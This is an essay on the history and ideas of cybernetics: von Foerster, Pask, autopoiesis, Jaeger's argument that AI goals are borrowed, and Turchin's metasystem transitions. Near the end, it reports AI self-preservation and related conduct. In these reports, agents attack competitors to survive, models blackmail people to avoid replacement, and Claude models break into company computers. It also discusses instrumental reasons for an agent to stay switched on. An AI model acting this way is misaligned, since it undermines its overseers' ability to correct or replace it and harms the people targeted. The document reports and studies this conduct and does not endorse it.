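Von Foerster developed his ideas at the Biological Computer Laboratory, which he opened on 1 January 1958 in the electrical engineering department of the University of Illinois. He prepared for it by spending a sabbatical with Warren McCulloch and Arturo Rosenblueth, according to Müller's *A Brief History of the BCL* (2000). W. Ross Ashby held a professorship there from 1961, and Gordon Pask, an English builder of teaching machines, and the Chilean biologist Humberto Maturana visited regularly. The laboratory also produced the doomsday equation. Müller considers the Numarete the laboratory's most interesting machine. It counted the objects placed in front of it using light-sensitive cells that all worked at once, whereas a conventional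 computer would have gone through the picture step by step.

Müller lists 25 grants, 15 of them from the US Air Force. The Navy, NASA and the Public Health Service also contributed, and the Army paid for a study called "Notation of Movement". The laboratory never supplied anything the armed forces found useful, but they accepted this for a decade.

This changed around 1970. Congress had passed the Mansfield Amendment, which limited military research money to projects with a direct military use. Its supporters wanted to restrain the armed forces during the Vietnam War, but it also cut off funding for civilian basic research like von Foerster's. At about the same time, the Air Force dissolved the office whose staff had supported him. Letters quoted in Müller's *The End of the Biological Computer Laboratory* show that in July 1970 von Foerster was traveling to Washington nearly every second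 week to look for new funding as his old sources closed. By August 1972 he was paying the laboratory's one remaining secretary himself.

He also applied to civilian agencies, and in February 1972 he asked the National Science Foundation for $917,841 to build a "problem solving interface" between citizens and society. In the projects of this period, people would ask terminals in their daily surroundings questions in ordinary language, and the system would add each question to a shared store of knowledge. One reviewer called a proposal "so incredible that I hardly know how to describe my reaction". The aim looks much less incredible today, but such systems took decades of faster computers and new methods to work, so von Foerster's later opinion that his chances had been "extremely good" is hard to accept.

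Von Foerster decided to retire in 1974, and the laboratory wound down over the next two years. It closed mainly because funding rules changed, although reviewers outside the military were not persuaded either. His ideas found a new audience among family therapists in California, then among management consultants and German sociologists. Historians of AI mostly overlooked the laboratory. Asaro, in *Heinz von Foerster and the Bio-Computing Movements*, attributes this to the historians' almost exclusive interest in digital computers and programs, whereas the laboratory had mostly built analog machines.

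### Pask's conversation theory

In the preface to his collected essays, *Understanding Understanding*, von Foerster (2003) credits Pask with an observation about teaching. Two people, one of whom knows something, sit in a room for a few days, and then both know it. Nothing has come in from outside, so the pair has reorganized itself.

Pask turned this into conversation theory in the 1970s. A teacher who only asks for the right answer can't tell whether a student has understood it or memorized it. Pask's test was "teachback", in which the student explains the topic to the teacher, including how to derive it from other topics. The teacher compares this explanation with their own, asks about the differences, and may revise their own. Two people agree on an understanding when each can reproduce the other's explanation. The feedback loop therefore runs through both of them, and neither is an outside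 observer of the other. Pask also allowed for conversations within one person, such as when someone argues both sides of a question.

Unlike much of second-order cybernetics, this led to experiments. Pask and his colleague Bernard Scott taught students an invented classification of Martian animals. Some students, whom Pask called serialists, preferred to master one small step at a time, while others, the holists, wanted an overall picture first. Students did much better when the teaching suited their preference. But a 2008 review by the psychologist Harold Pashler and three colleagues found almost no adequate evidence that matching teaching to learning styles helps. There is much better evidence for asking students to explain what they have learned.

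### Boundaries and goals

Suppose a landlord and a tenant share a house, and the landlord hires an engineer to find out why the heating costs so much. The engineer could define the system as the thermostat, the boiler and the rooms. Its goal is then 20°C, and it reaches that goal. But the boiler runs hardest from six in the evening, when the tenant comes home and turns the dial up to 23°C, until ten, when the landlord turns it back. If the engineer includes the landlord and the tenant in the system, the dial setting becomes a variable that they push in opposite directions, instead of the system's goal. The landlord wants this larger system to keep the bill small, while the tenant wants a warm evening. The engineer has to choose a goal before she can say whether the heating works well.

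Fischer (2014) calls the boundary of a system imaginary, something an observer projects. Some boundaries are still better than others. If we draw the boundary around only the boiler and the rooms, we cannot explain what happens at six o'clock, just as we cannot explain how Bateson's blind man walks if we leave out his cane.

Now the engineer puts a display in the hall that shows what the heating costs per hour. The tenant sees it and sets the dial to 21. The engineer's measurements have changed what she is measuring, so an accurate account of the smaller bill has to include her. Von Foerster borrowed a distinction from Pask that applies to her position. An observer can enter a system by stipulating its purpose, as the engineer does when she decides that the heating should save fuel. An observer can also stipulate their own purpose, as she does when she decides whether she is working for the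 landlord alone or for everyone in the house.

Von Foerster concluded that objectivity is nonsense. He defined it as the rule that an observer's properties must not enter the description, and objected that an observer without properties could not describe anything. That is true, but most scientists only want a description that doesn't depend on which observer gives it. Anyone who checks the engineer's thermometer, for example, will also read 21°C. Von Foerster's own example was a painting that Mr. X calls obscene, which he said tells us a lot about Mr. X and very little about the painting. The example suits his argument because obscenity, unlike temperature, can't be measured with an instrument that gives every observer the same reading.

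Von Foerster's best example is the sequence 8, 5, 4, 9, 1, 7, 6, 3, 2, 0, which looks random until someone notices that the digits are in alphabetical order in English. He measured order by how short a description a sequence allows. He argued that since people invent the language of the description, they also invent order and disorder. But Andrei Kolmogorov and others had proved in the 1960s that changing the language can change the length of the shortest description by at most a fixed amount, the length of a rule for translating between the two languages. The choice of language can therefore matter a great deal for a sequence of ten digits, but hardly at all for one of a billion.

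### Trivial and non-trivial machines

Von Foerster called a machine trivial if the same input always produces the same output. For example, a box with two buttons, A and B, and two lights, red and green, is trivial if each button always turns on one particular light. Either light can be assigned to each button, so there are 2 × 2 = 4 possible trivial boxes.

A non-trivial machine also has an internal state, which affects the output and can change with every input. With two states, the designer has to choose a light for each of the four combinations of button and state, which can be done in 2⁴ = 16 ways. The designer also has to choose the next state for each combination, in another 16 ways. That makes 16 × 16 = 256 machines. Here is one of them:

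| State | Button | Light | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | green | 1 |
| 1 | B | red | 2 |
| 2 | A | red | 2 |
| 2 | B | green | 1 |

If the box starts in state 1 and someone presses A, A, B, A, the lights are green, green, red, red. A person who concluded from the first two presses that A always turns the light green would be proved wrong by the fourth, although nothing in the box happens by chance.

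The number of possible machines grows very quickly. With four buttons, four lights and four states, there are 4¹⁶ × 4¹⁶, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, possible machines. A computer that checked a million of them every second would need almost 600,000 years to check them all.

Ashby built a real box of this type, with two switches and two lights. According to Stuart Umpleby's story in *Anecdotes* (2013), he spent many hours at his kitchen table trying to work out from the outside how it operated. Von Foerster used the box to argue that people who know exactly how to build a machine may still be unable to analyze one by watching it.

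This is right as a practical warning, but not as a general law. In 64 of the 256 machines, the state makes no difference to the lights, so they behave like trivial ones. The mathematician Edward Moore showed in 1956 that a long enough series of inputs will identify a machine, apart from internal differences that never affect its output, if the observer knows how many states it has and it can get from any state to any other. Whether a machine is predictable therefore depends partly on what the observer knows, which supports von Foerster's wish to include the observer. *Mind and Machine* adds that a designer can build a non-trivial machine entirely out of trivial ones. *The Having and Proliferation of Ideas* reports that the British cyberneticist Ranulph Glanville thought von Foerster might have been wrong about his own concept of the non-trivial machine.

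Von Foerster thought that schools try to turn children into trivial machines. In a talk from the early 1970s, he imagined a teacher asking when Napoleon was born. A pupil who says "1769" passes, but one who says "seven years before the Declaration of Independence" fails, although both answers are correct.

### Eigenforms

An eigenform is a stable result of applying an operation again and again to its own output. One of von Foerster's examples was to halve a number and add 1:

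x → x/2 + 1.

Starting from 0, this gives 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on. Starting from 10, it gives 6, 4, 3, 2.5, 2.25 and so on. Both sequences approach 2, and 2 itself doesn't change, because 2/2 + 1 = 2. To see why the starting point is irrelevant, subtract 2 from each new value:

(x/2 + 1) − 2 = (x − 2)/2.

Each step halves the distance from 2, just as a thermostat might halve the temperature error with each correction. After enough steps, nobody could tell from the result where the sequence began.

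Von Foerster used this to illustrate how objects arise for an observer. What people sense and how they move depend on each other. Choe (2007), in *Objects*, writes the loop as s = S(m) and m = M(s), where s is sensation and m is movement, so that s = S(M(s)). A baby reaching for a ball closes its fingers, feels the pressure, adjusts its grip and feels again, until further adjustments change nothing. On von Foerster's account, the resulting stable behavior is what the ball is for the baby. He called objects "tokens" for such behavior. Rocha (1996), in *Eigenbehavior and Symbols*, quotes his claim that stable behavior and a person's "grasp" of an object cannot be told apart.

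Repeating an operation doesn't always lead to a stable value. The rule x → 2x − 2 leaves 2 unchanged, but a sequence that starts at 2.1 goes to 2.2, 2.4 and 2.8 and keeps moving away from 2. The rule x → 1 − x alternates forever between two values unless it starts at 0.5, and x → x + 1 leaves no number unchanged. In *Eigenform*, the mathematician Louis Kauffman nevertheless holds that every repeated operation has an eigenform, even if only an imaginary one. If the operation is to draw a box around what is already there, repeating it forever gives an infinite nest of boxes, and adding one more box makes no difference. The construction is legitimate, but nobody can reach the infinite nest by drawing boxes, and an account of how objects arise needs operations that actually stabilize.

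The number example also proves less than it seems to. If perception always settled at 2 from any start, people would see the same object wherever they looked. Something outside the observer has to make a difference, and it is easy to add. Let the rule be

x → x/2 + c,

where the world supplies c. The sequence now settles at 2c, which is 2 when c is 1 and 6 when c is 3. An observer who quarters instead of halving settles at 4c/3, so the result depends on both the observer and the world. This agrees with Kauffman's example of a brick wall, which is solid to a person but transparent to a neutrino, a particle that passes through almost everything. He adds that thinking differently about the wall won't help anyone walk through it.

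### Choice and responsibility

In 1991 von Foerster began a lecture on ethics to family therapists in Paris by distinguishing decidable questions from those that are undecidable in principle. Whether 3,396,714 is divisible by 2 is decidable, because anyone who accepts the rules of arithmetic has to give the same answer. Some decidable questions take centuries to answer, and he gave the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles proved a few years later. Questions are undecidable in principle when no rules force an answer. He argued that these are the only questions people can really decide, because the rules already determine the answers to the rest.

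For von Foerster, the most important choice was whether to see oneself as apart from the universe, watching it through a peephole, or as part of it, so that every action changes both oneself and the universe. No argument compels either answer, so people are free to choose and responsible for what they choose. Von Foerster thought they often avoid this responsibility. In a hierarchy everyone can say they acted on orders, politicians say they have no choice, and scientists who write "it can be observed that" leave out who observed it. He had worked in a hierarchy of the worst kind himself. Müller records that he did basic physics research directed toward weapons for the Nazi regime, though apparently with no military result.

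He also distinguished morality, in which an independent observer tells others "thou shalt", from ethics, in which a participant can only say "I shall". He preferred to leave ethics implicit in how a person speaks and acts, but he did offer one imperative, to act always so as to increase the number of choices.

The argument about responsibility is attractive, but his examples of undecidable questions are doubtful. He included the origin of the universe because nobody saw it happen. Nobody saw the dinosaurs die out either, yet some accounts of their extinction fit the geological evidence better than others. Choosing to see oneself as apart from the universe or as part of it also doesn't determine how responsible someone will be. People can admit their mistakes or blame others whether they believe the universe is independent of them or that people construct reality together.

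Like Ashby's law of requisite variety, von Foerster's imperative counts possibilities whether or not anyone wants them. A doctor who adds 98 useless treatments to two good ones has given the patient fifty times as many choices and made a good decision harder. The imperative also doesn't settle whose choices count. A lock takes an option away from a burglar and protects many of the owner's, but counting options is an odd way to justify the lock. Still, the rule works well as advice to therapists, whose clients often believe that they have only one way to act. Von Foerster sometimes worded it as "I shall". In the Paris lecture, however, the figure of Ethics says that people "should" follow it, which makes it morality by his own distinction between ethics and morality.

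### Relativism

The idea that observers construct what they observe raises the question of whether any construction is as good as another. After a talk, the neuroscientist Karl Pribram told von Foerster that he agreed with everything but wanted to know why things in his laboratory still surprised him. Von Foerster answered that Pribram was so inventive that he even invented his surprises. This doesn't explain why Pribram could not choose which experiments would surprise him. The version of the eigenform that includes c gives a better answer, because an experimenter's result depends partly on their habits and partly on c, which those habits do not supply.

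In Paris, von Foerster told a story about a friend who grew up in Marrakesh on the street between the Jewish and Arab quarters. When von Foerster asked which side had been right, the friend said that both were, and that the problem was trust, not truth. This answer is wise about ways of life, but if one family thinks the well is poisoned and the other doesn't, one of them is wrong even if they trust each other completely.

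Kauffman is more moderate. He does not deny an underlying reality, and he argues that the theory avoids solipsism, the view that only one's own mind exists, to the extent that people share the same ways of perceiving. *Thinking in Eigenbehaviors as a Transdisciplinary Approach* (2017) similarly suggests that what people call reality could be a collection of eigenforms, which arise as several processes interact. Such views are hard to refute, but they are also much less radical than the claim that objectivity is nonsense.

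### Higher orders and the abstract observer

Second-order cybernetics studies observers, so someone could propose a third order to study the people who study observers, and then a fourth. When an interviewer asked about this, von Foerster replied that a third order would create nothing new, because the second already uses concepts that apply to themselves. Glanville, whom Mick Ashby quotes, argued that a third order reduces to the first, since someone who describes a second-order system from outside is again observing a system.

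Von Foerster's reply is sound if second-order cybernetics already includes everyone who practices it, because a third order would then add nothing. The reply is less convincing for a chain of separate observers. If a regulator checks a bank's auditors, for example, a parliamentary committee that checks the regulator may well discover something new.

Mick Ashby, in *Problems with Abstract Observers and Advantages of a Model-Centric Paradigm*, objects to the observer itself. Ashby, who maintains the digital archive of W. Ross Ashby's work, points out that people observe for a purpose, and that the purpose determines what they need to know. A neurologist needs a far more detailed model of a pig's brain than a butcher does. To call both of them observers hides the difference. He proposes to define the orders by the models that a regulator contains:

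- A first-order regulator has a model of the system it regulates.
- A second-order regulator also has a model of itself. A robot with one broken arm could then switch to doing its work with the other.
- A third-order regulator also has a model of acceptable behavior, and vetoes any planned action that violates it.

Ashby concludes that von Foerster's claim about the third order is "demonstrably false", but he has changed the meaning of "order". Von Foerster was counting levels of observation, and a model of acceptable behavior is a different kind of model, not a higher level of observation. Pask's version of the distinction, which Ashby lists, also addresses part of his complaint because it concerns the modeler's purpose. Ashby also relies on the good regulator theorem, which is too weak to support his claim that every regulator needs a model.

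Ashby's criticism of von Foerster's ethics is stronger. Reflecting on responsibility does not teach someone how to build a system that behaves well, just as recognizing that a pandemic calls for a vaccine does not teach someone how to make one. Ashby adds that people can use second-order cybernetics for good or evil. His own solution also has a gap. He treats ethical behavior as obedience to a society's laws and rules, so his third-order regulator would enforce cruel laws in a society that had them.

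### The shortage of testable results

Ashby also complains that second-order cybernetics has been stuck for years at the question "now what?" Its main propositions are hard to falsify. Von Foerster liked to quote Maturana's remark that anything said is said by an observer, and he defended it as a tautology from which much follows. A tautology can draw attention to something people have overlooked, but the heating engineer can't use it to predict how much her display will change the tenant's behavior.

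It is quite possible to make testable predictions about an observer who affects what they observe. In 1954 the American social scientist Herbert Simon asked whether a pollster can publish an accurate forecast of an election if the forecast itself changes votes. Suppose that a candidate's share of the vote will be

40 + 0.25p percent,

where p is the percentage that the pollster publishes. A forecast of 52% produces a result of 53%, so it is wrong. A forecast of 53% produces 53.25%. But a forecast of 53.33% produces 53.33%. Simon proved that such a self-consistent forecast exists whenever voters respond continuously, without sudden jumps. In von Foerster's terms it is an eigenform with the observer inside the system, and anyone can check it against the count on election night. Simon published it thirteen years before Mead gave her address.

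## Autopoiesis and whether machines can have purposes of their own

The heating engineer could choose where to draw the boundary of her system, but Humberto Maturana, the Chilean biologist whose remark about observers von Foerster liked to quote, thought that living things produce their own boundaries. In the early 1970s, he and his former student Francisco Varela developed this idea into the concept of autopoiesis, a system's continual production of its own parts and boundary. Other writers have since used the concept to argue that an AI system can only have goals that people give it.

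### The definition

Maturana's medical students in Santiago kept asking what all living things have had in common since life began. He could list features such as growth, heredity and reproduction, but he could not tell when the list was complete without already knowing what life was. Randall Beer, in *A Factory that Makes Itself*, calls such a list the "characteristics answer" to the question of what life is. Requiring reproduction, for example, would exclude most mules, which are sterile but clearly alive. The other usual answer is a list of ingredients.

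The word "autopoiesis" came to Maturana while a friend was telling him about Don Quixote, who had to choose between arms (*praxis*, action) and letters (*poiesis*, making). The definition that Maturana and Varela (1980) give in *Autopoiesis and Cognition*, the English edition of their work, has three parts:

- An autopoietic machine is a network of processes that produce components. The processes define the machine, whatever the components are made of.
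- By interacting, the components keep regenerating the network that produced them.
- The components also make the network a distinct unit in the space where they exist, because they form its boundary.

This depends on a distinction between organization and structure. A thing's organization is the set of relations that make it the kind of thing it is, and its structure is its actual parts and all the relations between them. A carpenter who replaces a table's pine legs with steel ones changes its structure. If he saws the legs off, he destroys its organization, and it is no longer a table. An organism's structure changes all the time while its organization stays the same.

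Ashby's homeostat kept four magnets near the center but did not make its own parts. An autopoietic machine keeps its own organization stable by making the parts that embody it. *Life After Ashby* was one attempt to interpret autopoiesis in Ashby's terms, and *Autopoiesis, Autonomy, and Organizational Biology* (2012) replies that the two frameworks rest on different and often incompatible assumptions.

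A cell meets the whole definition. Its metabolism makes proteins and lipids, which fold and assemble into enzymes and a membrane. The membrane controls what enters and leaves, which keeps conditions inside the cell suitable for the metabolism. A crystal fails because its organization is a fixed arrangement in space, and it grows only by adding molecules that already exist. *The Minary Primitive of Computational Autopoiesis* (2026) gives the example of a car factory, which fails because it makes cars and not more factories. A factory that made all its own tools, walls and wiring, and replaced them as they wore out, would be a candidate.

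Maturana and Varela left reproduction out of their definition of autopoiesis because a unit must exist before anything can reproduce it. A computer virus therefore does not meet the definition just by copying itself, although copying makes it look more alive than a factory. It does not make the processor that copies it or the memory that holds it, and the operating system determines where its file begins and ends.

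An AI agent usually consists of a language model and a program that calls the model repeatedly, saving notes between calls. Agents are a harder case because some rewrite their own notes and instructions, which then shape what they do next, forming roughly the kind of loop that autopoiesis requires. But the agent does not make the model, the chips or the electricity. Nor does it determine whether "the agent" means the model, the notes or the account it runs under. *Towards Open Complex Human-AI Agents Collaboration Systems for Problem Solving* (2025) nevertheless holds that an agent can be configured to be autopoietic, so that it rebuilds itself from within. An agent that restores its own damaged files is usefully repairing itself, but most of what it needs to run still comes from elsewhere.

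A defender could answer that the chips are only the agent's surroundings, like the water around a bacterium, and that the agent's real components are made of data. The definition may allow this, since it does not specify what kind of space the components must exist in. The first working example of autopoiesis was a computer program.

### A boundary on a grid

Varela, Maturana and Uribe (1974), in *Autopoiesis*, described a simulation of a minimal autopoietic system. It takes place on a grid with three kinds of particle, called substrate, catalyst and link. Dubois and Holmberg (2010) list its rules:

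1. When two substrate particles lie next to each other and to a catalyst, they turn into a link. The catalyst is unchanged.
2. At every step, each link has a fixed chance of breaking down into two substrate particles.
3. A link can bond to one or two other links, so links form chains.

Substrate can pass through a chain, but catalysts and loose links cannot. If a chain closes into a ring around a catalyst, substrate keeps drifting in and the catalyst keeps turning it into links. The loose links cannot get out, so there are usually some nearby to fill a gap. Suppose the ring has 12 links and each has a 1% chance of breaking down at every step. Without repairs, the ring would stay whole for 50 steps only about once in 400 attempts (0.99⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0024).

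In 1997 Barry McMullin and Varela found that the program contained a rule, missing from the published description, that kept loose links inside the ring from bonding to each other. Without this rule, the loose links tend to bond to one another and are no longer free to repair the ring. The model also falls slightly short of the definition of autopoiesis, because nothing in it produces a catalyst.

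Maturana and Varela claimed that a *physical* system is living if and only if it is autopoietic, and they never said that such a program was alive. Varela wrote in *Patterns of Life* (1997) that simulations can only help, not recreate life. But the two did not object to artificial life itself. They thought that people who refused to accept any synthetic system as living were afraid of losing their awe, and replied that the beauty of life "is not a gift of its inaccessibility to our understanding".

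### Whether a hospital is alive

Stafford Beer, a British pioneer of management cybernetics, had a leading role in Synco, a Chilean project to coordinate state-run industry by computer. According to *Emoción y finalidad en los sistemas vivos*, he offered to write the preface to the original book on autopoiesis. In the preface he went further than Maturana and Varela, writing that any cohesive social institution, including firms, universities, hospitals and whole countries, is autopoietic and therefore "necessarily alive". He reasoned that institutions survive and keep their identity even when their appearance and apparent purpose change completely. He thought this explained why reform is so hard. For example, when a man tries to change his life, his family insists he is still his old self.

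Varela rejected the idea that societies are autopoietic. As Whitaker (1995) recounts, he thought it "very farfetched" to describe social interactions as the production of components, and he saw nothing in a society that corresponds to a cell's membrane. He accused Beer and others of confusing autopoiesis with autonomy. An autonomous system, in his sense, is a closed network of interactions that maintains itself, whether or not it makes its own parts. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann tried to avoid the problem by treating communications, each of which leads to others, as the components of society. This comes closer to self-production, but it means that people are not part of society.

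Maturana and Varela planned an appendix on society but never agreed on what to put in it. Maturana later published his own view that a society is a medium in which living things keep themselves alive, and that a group whose workings ignore its members' lives is therefore not a society.

Varela's argument was stronger than Beer's. A hospital hires nurses but does not produce them as a cell produces enzymes. Beer's evidence that institutions keep their identity shows at most that they are autonomous, not autopoietic. The distinction matters for machines because an AI agent might one day maintain itself as a firm does, by paying others for what it needs.

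### Borrowed goals

Maturana and Varela called living systems "purposeless systems" and held that purposes belong to an observer's description, whether the observer is describing a bacterium or a car. Varela later changed his mind, and in a 2002 paper he and Andreas Weber argued that organisms do have purposes of their own, because an organism's own activity determines what counts as success or failure for it.

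Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, builds an argument about AI on this later view:

1. An organism must keep producing itself or die. Staying alive is therefore its goal, although nobody assigned it. Even a bacterium that swims toward food acts on its own behalf, without thinking or intending anything.
2. People supply an algorithm's objective, its data and the computer it runs on. It spends no effort on continuing to exist, and its owner can store it, erase it and load it again.
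3. An algorithm's goals are therefore always those of some living agent.
4. General intelligence includes setting one's own goals, so current AI cannot achieve it at any size.

*Glamour muscles* (Beaulieu and Kriegman, 2023) illustrates the second premise with a phone. Its maker can program it to beep urgently when the battery is low, but a flat battery doesn't harm the phone, which will work just as well when someone plugs it in tomorrow.

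Jaeger's paper appeared in a journal in 2024, and newer works have restated its argument with varying strength. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) draws the same contrast between organisms and artificial systems that get their goals from people. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) distinguishes judging one's own performance from having one's own standard of success. A program that learns from labeled pictures does neither. A thermostat does only the first, because it measures its own error but its owner chose the 20°C target. *From Maps to Metabolism* makes the strongest claim, that no purely computational process can generate its own norms, because it takes an observer to say that something is computing. Jaeger is less categorical, and expects that general AI, if anyone ever creates it, will come out of a biological laboratory.

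The strongest version of the claim does not follow from its premise. Even if an observer decides whether a machine's activity counts as computation, the machine still draws current and moves a robot's arm, and the argument leaves open whether this physical activity could have norms of its own.

Jaeger's third premise relies too much on where goals come from. A bacterium did not choose to seek sugar. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) traces organisms' basic values to natural selection, which shaped them long before any particular organism existed. If a goal that came from outside can become a bacterium's own, an outside origin alone cannot disqualify a machine from having its own goals. *A Matter of Time* (2026) more usefully emphasizes what is at stake. When a network maintains itself, some events preserve it and others lead to breakdown, so success and failure have meaning without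 any outside target.

Even so, the line between machines and organisms is not sharp. Fertility clinics freeze human embryos for years and then thaw them, so surviving storage does not separate the two. People's goals also often have little to do with survival. Jaeger briefly discusses suicide and animals that die for their relatives, but a composer who neglects her health to finish a symphony is a more ordinary case. Goals may have begun as ways of staying alive and later come to serve other ends as well.

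Gordon Pask, who built teaching machines, came closer than most engineers to making a machine that develops something nobody put into it. He grew metal threads in a chemical solution and supplied energy for growth to those whose output responded to sound. According to Beaulieu and Kriegman, the threads developed a sensitivity to vibration that he had not designed. But Pask still set the standard of success by deciding what to reward.

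### Two replies

One reply is that we can ascribe goals to an agent based on its behavior, as the 1943 definition allowed. To predict an agent's next move, we need to know what result it keeps correcting toward, but not whether that result matters to the agent. This does not refute Jaeger, who uses "goal" to mean something the agent has a stake in, but it does mean that we cannot use his argument to predict how an agent will behave.

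Ascribing goals freely has a drawback, however. *Agents Without Agency* (2025) treats agency as a status that people give to one another and to things, and that can change with the observer. Timaite and Castelle warn in it that a company may have an incentive to persuade the public that its models are agents, since blame can then fall on the model.

The other reply is that a system can be dangerous regardless of whose goals it pursues. A target-seeking torpedo can sink a ship even though people gave it its goal. An assigned goal can also lead to further goals that nobody assigned. An agent that has to deliver a report on Friday will fail if someone switches it off on Wednesday, so it has a reason to stay on. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) accepts that people impose an AI system's ends on it, much as a carpenter gives a bed its function, but it still treats these further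 goals as structural features that people will have to manage.

### What AI agents did in 2025 and 2026

Jaeger also predicted that algorithms would remain confined to a world of symbols for a long time and would need people to carry any effect beyond it. This was wrong, since the Claude models that broke into real companies' computers in 2026 needed no one to relay their commands. Those models were not, however, the free-running general AI that he considered extremely unlikely.

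He also wrote that machines have no drive to preserve themselves. *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) cites two relevant results from 2025. In one simulation, language-model agents short of resources put their own survival ahead of their assigned tasks and attacked competitors. In tests by Anthropic, models resorted to blackmail to avoid being replaced. This behavior does not show that survival mattered to the models, since they could have learned it from the writing of people, who mostly wanted to stay alive. But anyone who expected models not to resist replacement because they lacked this drive would have been wrong.

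OpenLife tests the idea more directly. Masumori and colleagues gave six agents access to the internet and a budget that shrank with every call to the model, and treated running out of money as death. Over about twelve weeks, the agents wrote essays, composed music and tried to earn a living, but none earned enough to outlast the initial balance of $600. From 9 May the researchers kept them running with an allowance of $15 a day. On day 85 a stranger paid $5, a third of a day's allowance, for a book of essays by one of the agents.

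The agents were also much worse at finding problems whose solution would keep them going than at solving problems they were given. This supports Jaeger's view, although the researchers attributed part of the failure to an internet built for humans, with phone checks and CAPTCHAs.

The agents' interest in survival was partly borrowed from the researchers, who could encourage it by editing a text file. The agents' software originally came with an instruction not to pursue self-preservation and a default of staying silent unless addressed. In late April the researchers removed both and described the agents to themselves as artificial life. Unprompted messages then rose steeply. Masumori and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate emergent behavior from the effects of these changes, and they do not claim autopoiesis.

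Jaeger's claim that algorithms cannot deal with ambiguous or misleading information has held up less well. People may still be better at this, but "cannot" is too strong. One agent did accept and use a password-like key from an unsolicited email before checking who had sent it. But the agents then began to record how much they trusted each contact, and when one of them exposed a fraudulent job site, the others received a warning.

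The argument holds only as a claim about present machines and what they have at stake. No AI system yet makes the parts it depends on, and none has anything to lose by failing in the way a starving bacterium does. In that sense, their goals are not their own. Even that claim could become doubtful if an agent paid for its own computers and nobody kept a copy, since it would then be autonomous in Varela's sense and could be permanently lost. An agent without a metabolism might still resist being switched off, so a company that wants to know whether its agent will do so has to test it.

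## Metasystem transitions, the global brain and cybernetic immortality

The Soviet computer scientist Valentin Turchin was willing to treat society as a kind of organism. Varela saw nothing in a society that corresponds to a cell's membrane, but Turchin looked for levels of control rather than boundaries. In *The Phenomenon of Science* (1977), he described evolution as a series of metasystem transitions. In each transition, systems join together and a new level of control appears over them. He thought human minds might join together next. His later colleague Francis Heylighen expected superhuman intelligence to come from a network of people and machines rather than from a self-improving machine.

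### From cells to society

The book came out in New York because, according to the historian Loren Graham's foreword, a leading Soviet publisher had accepted it but dropped it when Turchin got into political trouble. Turchin had signed letters against a crackdown on dissidents in 1968 and defended the physicist Andrei Sakharov in 1973, and he lost his job in 1974. Although he wrote the book before these troubles began, he already warned in it that people could distort a theory of society as one organism to justify a totalitarian state.

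A metasystem transition happens when several copies of some system join into a larger one and a mechanism appears that controls what they do. Turchin and the systems scientist Cliff Joslyn, in Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Metasystem Transition*, give the example of an army formed from conscripts. If A is the most advanced activity of the old systems, the transition creates a new activity, A′, which consists of controlling A:

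control of A = A′.

Turchin used this formula to build a ladder from single cells to human society:

| What comes under control | New activity | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Movement | A cell with whip-like flagella can swim |
| Movement | Irritability, or simple reflex | The cell moves when something touches it |
| Irritability | Complex reflex | An animal's reaction also depends on its current goal |
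| Reflexes | Associating | A dog learns to salivate at a whistle |
| Associating | Thinking | A person without a hammer drives a nail with a bronze bust of Napoleon |
| Thinking | Culture | A tribe shares words and a way of counting |

The most interesting step is the one from associating to thinking. A dog may know that it can drag a bench, and it will jump over a fence if someone puts the bench there. But unless it has been trained to, it won't fetch the bench itself, because it can't picture the bench at the fence as a goal. Turchin described the missing ability as a search. Suppose situation A can lead to B, C or D, D can lead to I, and I can lead to the goal, Z. An animal that knows only these single moves is stuck at A. A person can imagine different chains of moves until they find A → D → I → Z.

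In the chapter *On the Path Toward the Human Being*, Turchin adds the law of branching growth of the penultimate level, which says that the controlled systems multiply most after the new control has begun to form, because having more of them helps only then. He thought this explained the large human cerebral cortex, since a bigger store of associations became useful once the brain could rearrange them.

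The ladder describes well what was new at each stage, but Turchin and Joslyn also thought that metasystem transitions provided an objective measure of evolutionary progress. For the measure to be objective, two people who studied the same history would have to count the same transitions, and the definition is too loose to ensure that. Turchin and Joslyn call the joining of cells into multicellular organisms the classic example, yet the 1977 ladder leaves it out because Turchin thought it changed only the structure of living things and not what they did. He counted an anthill as a metasystem but dismissed it as a dead end. The later definition also allows a transition involving only one system, so any new control mechanism qualifies. With a definition this loose, a historian can find a metasystem transition behind almost any advance.

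### Super-beings and human plankton

In 1977 Turchin had no doubt that people's nervous systems would one day exchange information directly. He thought this would probably merge individual souls into a single consciousness that need never die. But he wondered whether human beings were suitable material for this and whether future people would want it. He advised them to keep as many possibilities open as they could. He saw no way for people of his own time to take part, and thought that only what they had created would remain of them.

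He was much bolder in *The Cybernetic Manifesto* (1990), which he and Joslyn had written in October 1989. It was an early text of the Principia Cybernetica Project, an attempt to build a whole philosophy on cybernetics and evolution, and it is still on the project's website, Principia Cybernetica Web. Turchin and Joslyn predicted a world society with a world government. They also predicted "human super-beings", groups of people joined through their nervous systems, and presented these as a way for an individual to become immortal. Their argument for this "cybernetic immortality" goes as follows:

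1. A person is a form of organization of matter, and consciousness belongs to its highest level of control.
2. This organization can survive a partial change of material, and perhaps a complete one.
3. Natural selection needed death, because it tested new genes by building new bodies, and the old bodies had to make room.
4. Cultural evolution takes place in human brains, so every death now destroys a source of new ideas.
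5. Death has therefore become "an evolutionary absurdity".

The first two premises are the same as those of mind uploading and have the same difficulties. The next two are new, but they overlook that deaths can make room for new ideas as well as for new people. In 2019 the economist Pierre Azoulay and two colleagues reported that after eminent life scientists died early, outsiders published more in their fields, and that this work was unusually influential. This finding doesn't justify death, because a person's reasons for wanting to live don't depend on what is good for evolution. The manifesto would have been stronger without this part of the argument.

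Principia Cybernetica Web's *Cybernetic Immortality*, which Heylighen wrote with Turchin and Joslyn, describes a gentler route. A computer works with someone for so long that it can anticipate all their reactions, and separating the two no longer makes sense. When the person dies, the computer carries on "as if nothing had happened". This resembles the portable computer that Moravec offered to squeamish readers and has the same weakness, since a machine that can predict someone need not be that person. The three concede that their ideas about immortality are still abstract and vague.

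The best-known part of the manifesto concerns the people who would not join the super-being. Turchin and Joslyn insisted that joining must be voluntary, and they expected only a small part of humanity to do it. The rest would live on as "human plankton". But they also wrote that the integrated part would control the universe and that the others would be unable to compete with it. Anyone who refused would then lose all influence over their future, so the choice would not be very free.

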